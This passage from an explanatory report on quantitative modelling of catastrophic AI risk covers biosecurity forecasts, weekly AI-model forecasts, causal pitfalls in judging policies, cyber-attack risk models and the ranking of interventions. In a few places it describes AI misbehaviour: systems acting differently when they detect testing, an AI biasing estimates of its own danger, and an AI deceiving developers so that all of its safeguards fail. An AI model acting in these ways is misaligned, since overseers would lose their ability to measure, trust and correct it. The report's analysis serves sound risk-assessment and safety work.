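The safeguards' value depends on how likely the influenza scenario is. If it has a 10% chance, and the safeguards do nothing otherwise, they reduce the annual risk by 0.085 percentage points on average, a tenth of the 0.85 above.

Most of the experts expected the abilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the virology test and found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top team in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that this result should have raised the forecast for 2028 to about 1.5%.

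A later survey suggests that it didn't. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports asking 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader outcome, which also counted outbreaks causing a trillion dollars of damage. FRI began planning this survey only in August 2025, months after o3's result, yet the median forecast was still 0.3%. The participants weren't the same as in the first study, and some may not have known about o3. Another possibility is that the first group imagined more than a test score. Someone who expects an ability after 2030, but has to suppose it arrives in early 2026, may picture AI that is ahead of schedule in every respect.

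In the later survey, forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, and the models dated from mid-2025.

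When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a repeat of the trial in 2030 to find that 11% of the AI group succeeded, far below the scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. The tasks differ, but most participants thought success at one would correlate with success at the other. For these forecasters, the safeguards' expected benefit over the next few years would be much smaller than 0.85 points.

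### Weekly forecasts from AI models

Surveys like these take months, and by the time they appear the AI has changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, launched in September 2026, uses AI models to make forecasts every week. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with no more than one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The main forecast is the median of their answers. A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and it counts as an AI catastrophe if AI is the proximate cause.

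The table compares the models' forecasts from 10 September 2026 with the median forecasts of FRI's human expert panel, which answered similar questions in May and June.

| By the end of | AI catastrophe: models | AI catastrophe: experts | Any catastrophe: models | Any catastrophe: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

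The models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). AIRO's membership changes as new models come out, and this alone can change the result. If another model at 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to around 7% without any new information about the risk. All four models at launch also came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share some biases.

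AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest score any AI will have on the Epoch index in six months, then forecasts the risk again assuming faster or slower progress than expected. In September, the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile (a score it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded), its forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Applied to the 0.47%, that would give roughly 0.67%.

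The human experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), considered a much bigger difference in progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% after slow progress and 5% after rapid progress. FRI writes that such scenarios "partially identify" how much risk rapid progress adds.

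### Whether to trust the models

The Forecasting Research Institute's main evidence for the models is ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. The questions come from public data, such as share prices, and from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction platforms.

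FRI acknowledges that it last surveyed the superforecasters in 2024 and has extrapolated their performance since then. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and rarely updated their forecasts. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in the model's instructions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price by August 2026.

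AIRO's models don't seem to be copying in this way, since their forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is three times the experts'. But that difference doesn't show that the models' forecast is accurate. ForecastBench is only indirect evidence of their accuracy, because AIRO chooses models for their general ability, whereas Cassi's leading system combines several models with a search process designed for forecasting.

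The longer horizon matters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in FRI's earlier tournament on existential risk, people's accuracy on near-term forecasts did not correlate with how large they thought the risk was. A good record on ForecastBench would therefore be a weak reason to prefer 6% to 2% for 2050. It would be even weaker evidence about a policy's effect, because nobody can observe what happens both with and without the policy.

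### A policy as a sign and a policy as a cause

Even a perfectly accurate forecaster can give a misleading answer about a policy's effect. Like the laboratories that choose strict security, governments that adopt a law may already be more careful than others. Or they may have passed the law because something alarmed them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will soon give dangerous help to people who want to start an epidemic. A screening law would halve the risk of such an epidemic whether or not AI gives this help, but governments are much more likely to pass the law if it does. All the numbers in this example are invented.

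| | Probability | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives dangerous help | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% | 1% |
| AI gives little help | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The law passes with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and in two-thirds of those cases AI is giving dangerous help. If the law doesn't pass, the chance of dangerous help is only about 5%. The forecasts are therefore

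- given that the law passes: 0.67 × 1% + 0.33 × 0.1% = 0.70%
- given that it doesn't pass: 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.2% ≈ 0.29%

A law that halves the risk seems to more than double it. To find its real effect, the chance of dangerous help has to stay at 20% in both calculations:

- if somebody imposes the law: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%
- if somebody blocks it: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%

In symbols, with s for the state of the world before the decision and Σ for a sum over all such states,

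P(catastrophe | adopted) = Σ P(s | adopted) × P(catastrophe | adopted, s)

P(catastrophe | do(adopt)) = Σ P(s) × P(catastrophe | adopted, s)

The "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention, such as turning on the sprinkler in his garden example. The second formula works only if s includes everything that affects both the law's chances of passing and the risk.

The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose governments are equally likely to be careful or careless, and the risk is 0.2% under careful ones and 0.6% under careless ones. Careful governments pass a law 80% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time, but the law has no effect on the risk. The forecast is 0.28% given that the law passes and 0.52% given that it doesn't, so the law appears to cut the risk by almost half.

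Williams and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having participants assume the same AI ability with and without the safeguards. Other differences could remain. Countries that require screening might also be better at detecting outbreaks, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are. Those countries might instead be reacting to a recent attack, which would make the safeguards look less effective than they are.

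AIRO's factor of 1.42 is harder to interpret as a causal effect. A high score in March 2027 would be a sign that progress will stay fast until 2030, and perhaps that companies are racing and governments are leaving them alone. A rule that held the score down for six months might change none of this, so it might not remove the extra risk.

If a repeat of Active Site's trial found that AI raised the novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. Cancelling the repeat would keep forecasters from seeing that result, but it would not make an outbreak less likely.

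### Better questions about a policy

The simplest question, "What is the probability of an epidemic in 2028 if the law passes in 2027?", invites the misleading 0.70% in the example. Several other wordings come closer to the law's effect:

- **Fix the circumstances.** "Assume that AI gives dangerous help. What is the probability with the law, and without it?" The answers are 1% and 2%. The funder has to ask again for the case of little help, and then weight the two results by how likely each case is.
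- **Make adoption accidental.** "Suppose a lottery decides whether the law passes. What is the probability if it does, and if it doesn't?" The answers are 0.28% and 0.56%.
- **Start from the day before the decision.** "Take the world as it is on the eve of the vote. How would the probability differ between a yes and a no?" This rules out differences that arose earlier, but the forecaster must still imagine the same eve for both results.

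The lottery gives the cleanest comparison but is also the least realistic. A law that passed by chance might have few supporters and weak enforcement, so whoever writes the question should specify how strictly officials will apply it. They should also specify whether other policies may change in response. If the law leads governments to drop another safeguard, that is part of its effect, and an instruction to "hold everything else fixed" would leave it out of the forecast.

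AI forecasters could help test these wordings, since they can answer the same question many times without tiring. A large gap between their answers to the simple question and the lottery question would show that the models were treating the law partly as a sign of something else, but not that the lottery answer was right.

A funder usually can't impose a law, only pay for a campaign that makes it more likely. If the campaign raises the law's chances by five percentage points in both cases in the example, it reduces the risk by 0.05 × 0.28, or 0.014 percentage points. But governments might pass the law anyway once AI gives dangerous help. If the campaign makes a difference only when AI gives little help, the reduction is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.004 points, less than a third as much. The funder therefore also needs to forecast when the campaign would change the vote.

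## Quantitative models of AI-assisted cyber attack

Forecasters have more data on cyber crime than on epidemics that kill 100,000 people, which are rare. Cyber crime happens every day, and governments, police forces and security companies publish figures on it. Researchers can therefore base some of an argument model's numbers on these records and on tests of AI systems on some of the skills attackers need, but the rest still come from judgement.

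The research organisation SaferAI has built quantitative models of AI-assisted cyber attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

### From a kind of attack to a yearly cost

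Murray and colleagues first choose scenarios, each defined by its attacker, target and general method. The attackers range from hobbyists to the top units of the most capable states. Combining the categories gives 560 possibilities, so the team kept those that were plausible, common in the past and likely to be affected by AI. These criteria favour familiar kinds of attack over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking on its own behalf.

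The second step splits each scenario into four factors:

Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues treat attackers and attempts as separate factors because AI could draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster. They break down the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 groups by purpose. The steps in the model are joined by an AND gate, so an attack succeeds only if every step does. Some steps can be done in more than one way. If two ways work 40% and 30% of the time, an attacker who can try both independently succeeds at that step 58% of the time. An attacker who has to commit to one way succeeds at most 40% of the time, so the model uses a separate "CHOICE" gate for that case.

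Smaller steps are easier to match to evidence and show where an attack is most likely to fail. But a very detailed model leaves out paths that an expert would have allowed for when judging a larger step. Experts may also imagine different versions of a small step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

In the third step, the team estimates each factor for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They use incident reports, crime statistics and case studies, mostly from the two or three years before AI use became widespread among attackers. A specialist then reviews each model. To test this review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. Figures for how often individual attack steps succeed are scarce, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims can report only the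 attacks they notice.

### From a test score to a change in risk

The fourth step is to find evidence of what AI can do. Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and picked five from across the range.

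The fifth step connects the scores to the model. Experts estimate the value of each factor, assuming that a given task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve and that attackers have full use of the system. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and answer again.

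An earlier pilot study by the same group, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), did this for one probability in a cyber risk model. Experts put it at 25% without AI and 30–35% with the AI of the time, though they disagreed widely. In a full model with ten factors and five tasks, each expert makes 50 estimates per round. For the larger study, nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, each produced by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a different professional profile.

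In the last step, a program fits a distribution to each answer and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes all its inputs from one expert, whereas Bates's simulation mixed different people's answers.

For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of the fitted distribution is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most likely value. If an expert thinks ten groups are most likely but anything from 5 to 60 is possible, the average is 17.5. The upper end of the range can therefore matter more to the result than the best guess does.

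### Results for nine kinds of attack

The study estimated the risk at two levels of AI ability. The lower level matched the best public results in October 2025, when AI could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The higher level assumed AI could solve every task in both. The table shows the direction of change at the lower level.

| Scenario | Attackers | Risk with the AI of October 2025 | What changed |
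|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Lone amateurs | Up, by the most | Many more attacks, with more convincing messages |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people | Up | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
| Stealing and selling access | One to three people | Up | Better chance of success |
| Denial of service (overloading a website) | Crime group | Up | Better chance of success |
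| Ransomware, small company | Crime group | Up | More attackers, and more successes for each |
| Ransomware, large company | Crime group | Down | Slightly more successes, but smaller ransoms |
| Sabotage of a small power utility | Highly capable institutions | Up | Better chance of success |
| Sabotage of a large power utility | Highly capable institutions | Up | Better chance of success, but little help yet with the hardest part |
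| Espionage | Top state unit | Down | All four factors fell |

The estimated risks were even greater at the higher level. For the large utility, the simulated experts thought AI able to solve every benchmark task could probably also help with the most difficult real attacks.

To compare the factors, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a way of dividing a result among its causes. Because the model multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of the number by which AI multiplies it. Here is an example with invented figures:

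| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 | 2 | 54% |
| Attempts per attacker | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 32% |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Expected annual damage | $10 million | $36 million | 3.6 | 100% |

In the study, the main cause varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts. According to the simulated experts, attackers who made many more attempts would run into infrastructure limits and a greater risk of arrest. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in the totals, so better data on one factor, such as the number of attackers, would leave much of that uncertainty in place.

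The two falls are probably not evidence that AI protects large companies or defence contractors, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this alone can lower an average. They did, however, suggest that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Suppose the baseline comes from the expert described above, with a best guess of 10 groups, a range of 5 to 60 and an average of 17.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the number to 12, with a range of 8 to 16, the new average is 12. The average has fallen by almost a third even though the best guess has risen by a fifth. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem, which may also have hidden part of the increase in other scenarios.

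Only one scenario had estimates from both human and simulated experts, and it suggests that either the simulated experts underestimated the risk or the humans overestimated it. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI, even though it could, by definition, do everything the weaker one could. The human experts weren't always consistent either. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

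Another reason to doubt the phishing result is that phishing works by deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. The largest increase in the study is therefore in the scenario where the benchmarks are least relevant to the attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of their exact figures yet, but think the comparisons may help set priorities.

### How a bottleneck points to a defence

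A bottleneck is a step at which most attacks fail. AI that makes this step easier can raise the risk sharply, even if it does little elsewhere. These probabilities are invented:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Spreading through it | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Causing the damage | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Whole attack | 0.04 | 0.24 |

AI makes the attack six times as likely to succeed, mostly by helping it spread. A defence that cancelled AI's help with spreading would reduce the chance of success to 0.06, whereas one that cancelled its help with getting in would reduce it only to 0.16. An AI company could use this result to decide which ability its safeguards should restrict first.

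As in Carlsmith's chain, halving any of the three probabilities would halve the risk. But a defence that lowers one step's probability by ten percentage points reduces the risk most when applied to the least likely step, the bottleneck. Lowering 0.4 to 0.3 removes a quarter of the risk, while lowering 0.8 to 0.7 removes an eighth.

Looking only at probabilities misses steps that nearly always succeed but take months. Murray and colleagues describe an alternative by Rodriguez and colleagues, who call a step a bottleneck if it uses at least 10% of the resources an attack needs, and then estimate how much AI reduces the resources used in that step. SaferAI's models would represent such a saving as more attempts per year, without identifying which step it came from.

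Across the nine scenarios, AI's help mattered most for getting into systems, running malicious software and causing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios. The models assume that defenders don't respond and that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the results by the probability that attackers obtain unrestricted access. A funder could then compare improving AI safeguards with improving security for potential targets.

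### Testing whether a threshold has been crossed

Regulators and AI companies often need to decide whether a system is too dangerous to release, which is a narrower question than a funder's. Most leading companies have published thresholds for cyber risk, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that few contain numbers. Microsoft's threshold, for instance, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with limited skills. The start-up Magic is an exception, as its threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

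Jackson and colleagues propose turning a threshold into a Bayesian network. The modeller breaks the threshold's wording into variables and takes their probabilities from tests, incident data and expert judgement. The final variable is the level of risk, which might be low, medium, high or intolerable. When new evidence arrives, the program updates the whole network.

In an invented example, a regulator starts with a 10% probability that an AI system takes phishing past the intolerable level. A test gives a warning 80% of the time if the system does so and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After a warning, the probability is

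(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

If the rule is to delay release above 25%, the warning is enough to trigger a delay. A second warning, treated as independent evidence, would raise the figure to 64%. But if the second test used nearly the same tasks as the first, it might add almost no new evidence, so the network has to include what the tests have in common.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show where the probabilities might come from. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on automated AI messages, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. That could inform a variable for how persuasive the messages are. Other figures are harder to use. Recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but the count doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused. Security companies'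 reports may also exaggerate threats, because the companies sell protection.

The phishing network is an illustration of the method, and the threshold behind it is still vague. The threshold refers to attackers' methods outpacing defences, or to a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat. Turning these phrases into variables makes disagreements easier to find, but somebody still has to decide how large a shift is intolerable. Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to make this decision and that it can't be made by statistical methods.

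SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones. Each step depends only on the previous step and the AI's test score. This is enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not to work backwards, for example from a successful attack to the AI ability that probably made it possible. Jackson and colleagues want a network that can work backwards and that includes defences and other influences shared by several kinds of attack. Such a network requires more probability estimates.

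### Starting from the AI system

Both methods require the modeller to know which attacks or thresholds to study. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) starts from the AI system instead. An assessor goes through the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can do with its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each of these, the assessor looks for ways the system could cause harm, whether it does a job well or badly, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

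A workbook guides the assessor, who records assumptions and places each risk in a band instead of giving an exact probability. The suggested formula has three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse | ability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, their product is 0.0009, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A safeguard that halved the chance of misuse would lower the result to 0.00045. That is still in the same band, so comparing bands wouldn't show that the safeguard worked. Bands this wide are more suitable for a first search for dangers than for choosing between two safeguards of similar value.

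Murray and colleagues think the search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. SaferAI's nine scenarios, by contrast, cover only part of cyber crime and can't be added up to give the total risk. The two approaches could be used in sequence, with a broad search to find the dangers and then detailed models of the most serious ones.

### Difficulties that all three methods share

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, including Murray and Wisakanto, draws on a meeting of 22 experts to list the limitations of these methods. One is that most current models treat their inputs as independent. Yet an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others, and more people may attempt an attack once it becomes easier, so the models can misstate the total risk. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so five inputs have ten pairs and ten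 inputs have 45. Estimating every relationship would add numbers that nobody knows well, which is a reason to keep models small.

Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, but a standard Bayesian network can't represent this feedback directly because it can't contain a loop. Modellers can include a copy of each variable for every month or year, so that one month's attacks affect the next month's defences, but this multiplies the number of inputs. They could instead replace a simple model often, or simulate attackers and defenders as agents that respond to each other. Some participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep its models current.

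Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once AI systems can solve every task, so a risk model that relies on them can't reflect further improvement. Developers may train their systems to do well on a particular test, and a system may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Participants favoured tests built for specific scenarios and saw promise in the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses.

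Incident records could correct some of these errors, but even for cyber crime, it is difficult to check a model's total against actual events. The records rarely show whether the attacker used AI, and sources disagree widely about the damage. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, there will also be fewer attacks without it to compare with, and researchers may need more trials like Active Site's.

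Simulated experts would make frequent updates practical, but participants worried about using AI to judge the dangers of AI. The AI making the estimates may share blind spots with the system it assesses, and a capable enough system might have reasons to bias the estimates.

The paper recommends comparing several models built on different assumptions. Models that disagree about the yearly damage may still rank interventions the same way. That ranking can be enough for a funder, but not for a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. If the models cover only some of the ways an attack could happen, their total damage estimate is closer to a minimum than to a safe upper limit.

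### What the law asks of developers

Some developers now have to do this kind of work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the AI Act's rules to providers of the most advanced models, and its signatories commit to estimating and modelling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their assessments and safeguards. It covers risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars of damage.

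Neither rule specifies a method, and the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues finds no consensus on the state of the art. Two companies could therefore assess similar systems with different models and publish results that nobody can compare. Aviation rules are more specific. According to Murray and colleagues, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

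Touzet and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance. The workshop participants added that no organisation should audit a developer it also works for. They wanted legal protection for companies that reveal a danger before they have a remedy. They also wanted restrictions on who sees the details, since a precise model of an attack could help an attacker.

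Even a good model may not estimate the quantity a law uses. SaferAI's models estimate average yearly damage, while California's billion-dollar limit applies to a single attack. A thousand attacks that each cost a million dollars do the same total damage as one that costs a billion, but only the billion-dollar attack would reach the limit. Murray and colleagues also warn that the models probably don't capture rare, extreme losses well. To apply the limit, a developer would need a separate estimate of how often one attack could cause at least a billion dollars in damage.

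## Which parameters decide the ranking

Which intervention to fund often depends on different inputs from those that determine the size of a risk. The table compares the eight cases covered so far.

| Case | Output | Are interventions modelled? | Input that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and nuclear war (Barrett) | Risk removed per dollar | Yes, two, with costs | Annual probability of nuclear war |
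| Superintelligence (Baum and colleagues) | Probability of catastrophe | Yes, but without estimated effects | Chance that people give the AI safe goals |
| MTAIR map | Diagram, mostly without numbers | Research agendas, without numbers | Number of breakthroughs still to come |
| Carlsmith's six premises | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 | No | Alignment difficulty and disempowerment |
| Survey of AI risk (Bates) | Spread of risk estimates | No | Whether AI with some power could disempower nearly everyone |
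| Conditional trees (McCaslin and colleagues) | Expected change in a forecast | No | Nearer events, such as administrative disempowerment |
| Biosecurity safeguards (Williams and colleagues) | Risk with and without safeguards | Yes, two, but only as a package | Chance that AI enables novices to make a virus |
| Cyber attack (Murray and colleagues) | Expected annual damage | No | Varies by scenario, often the chance of success |

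Only Barrett's model has two separate options, each with an effect and a cost. Four of the models contain no interventions, so the last column shows what changes the estimate or forecast, which may not be what would change a funder's choice.

A funder could add an intervention to most of these models by estimating how it changes one input. In a post on scenario planning, Convergence Analysis counts 26 parameters in the MTAIR map and considers it an advantage that a strategy can be modelled as a change to one of them. It also calls the method fragile, because a simple diagram probably doesn't capture how an unprecedented risk works.

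### When the total risk cancels out

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if every premise in a chain is true, and P is the product of their probabilities. An intervention that cuts one premise's probability by a fraction r lowers the total to P × (1 − r), so it removes P × r. If it costs c,

risk removed per dollar = P × r / c

For two interventions on the same chain, P is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Intervention 1 is better value if

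r₁ / c₁ > r₂ / c₂

Suppose an alignment programme cuts the probability of one of Carlsmith's premises by 10% for $20 million, and a scheme for reporting AI accidents cuts the probability of another by 6% for $10 million. The reporting scheme removes 0.6% of the total risk per million dollars, and the alignment programme removes 0.5%. The reporting scheme is better value whether the total risk is 0.1% or 20%, roughly the estimates of FRI's sceptics and concerned experts. The two groups would only need to agree on what each intervention would achieve to agree on the ranking.

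An intervention's effect may be reported in percentage points instead of as a fraction. If the intervention takes d points off a premise with probability p, then r = d / p, so that premise's probability affects the ranking, while the other premises' probabilities still cancel out. A fixed cut in percentage points therefore reduces the risk most at a bottleneck, as in the cyber attack example.

### When the total matters again

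The total risk matters if the money has other uses. The reporting scheme removes 1.2 percentage points of risk if the total is 20%, but only 0.006 points if it is 0.1%. If the same 10 million dollars could remove 0.1 points of some other, equally serious danger, the scheme is worth funding in the 20% case and not in the 0.1% case.

P also matters when different catastrophes compete for money, because each has its own P. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which the largest extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 per year and the next largest is 1 in 10 billion. Cutting the largest by a tenth removes 20,000 times as much risk as halving the next largest. With a gap that wide, even very poor estimates of what each intervention achieves would leave the order unchanged.

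When one catastrophe can happen in several ways, the ranking depends on the probability of each route. Suppose misaligned AI and deliberate misuse are independent routes to the same catastrophe, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. An intervention that cuts the misalignment route by a fraction r₁ removes r₁ × q₁ × (1 − q₂), because it achieves nothing if misuse causes the catastrophe anyway. At equal cost, it beats an intervention against misuse if

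r₁ × q₁ / (1 − q₁) > r₂ × q₂ / (1 − q₂)

If misalignment has a probability of 0.5 and misuse 0.1, cutting misalignment by a fifth removes nine percentage points of risk, while eliminating misuse removes only five.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also considers organisational failures and competition that pushes developers to take risks. It argues that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one route, but that a claim about the overall risk requires checking the other routes and any weaknesses they share. Some of the paper's routes lead to a disaster that becomes permanent only if recovery fails. In another, people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back, without any sudden disaster. Preparing to rebuild after a collapse could help with the disaster routes but would probably do little about the gradual one.

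The paper gives no probabilities, so it can't rank interventions, but it distinguishes two causes of joint failure that call for different interventions. Two essential services might fail together because both depend on the same faulty AI model, or because a failure in one brings down the other. Using a different model in one service addresses the shared fault. If failures spread between services, a backup that lets each run without the other may be more useful. Knowing only that the services tend to fail together doesn't show which remedy is needed.

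Sienicki and Sienicki also note that links between failures don't always change the expected loss. If two services each have a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, the expected loss is $200 million whether or not the failures are linked. But the chance of losing both is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always fail together. The link therefore matters much more for preventing a collapse that requires both failures than for reducing average damage.

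### Safeguards that fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent harm. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be better than all ten.

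A shared cause can produce results between these extremes. In an invented example, there is a 5% chance that an AI can deceive its developers so well that every safeguard fails. Otherwise, each safeguard fails independently about 5.3% of the time, so each still fails 10% of the time overall.

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
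| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

With three safeguards in place, adding a fourth of the same kind removes only about 0.3% of the remaining risk. A safeguard that fails 40% of the time, but works just as well against a deceptive AI as against any other, would remove 60% of that risk. The r of a new safeguard is the chance that it works when all the others have failed, which can be very different from how often it works in general.

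For the same reason, Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they fail more often. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. For example, developers may be unwilling to accept a "safety tax", the sacrifice needed to make a system safe, often in performance. Several techniques could then fail at once because nobody uses them.

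The comparison is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strongly the failures are correlated. It also leaves out safety evaluations and most measures outside AI training, though Dung and Mai consider these promising because they work so differently. Developers also can't simply combine every technique. Training on human feedback fits easily into how companies build models today, but IDA and debate (in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge) assume that an AI learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process.

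### Why large projects can't be judged one at a time

Projects against unrelated catastrophes can also affect each other's value if they cost enough to make society noticeably poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of present and future consumption that society would give up to avert it, and the cost as the share it would have to give up.

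In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve the world's future consumption unless averted. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption. Averting one is worth 40% if the other is still coming, so each project passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone. Welfare in the table is minus the sum of 1 / consumption at the two dates, so a loss counts for more when people are already poor.

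| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best policy is to avert exactly one of the two catastrophes. Once society has agreed to avert one, averting the other is worth only 33% of what remains, which is less than the 35% it costs.

In their general model, benefits add up but costs multiply. If B is the benefit of a project and K its cost, both in terms of welfare, the best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

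(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of all the (1 + K)s)

Suppose averting a large catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and averting each of two smaller ones has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

| Catastrophes averted | Value |
|---|---|
| The large one | 1.33 |
| The large one and one small one | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both small ones | 1.41 |

A government that began with the best single project would avert the large catastrophe, then avert one of the small ones, and then stop. It would never find the best combination, which does not include averting the large one.

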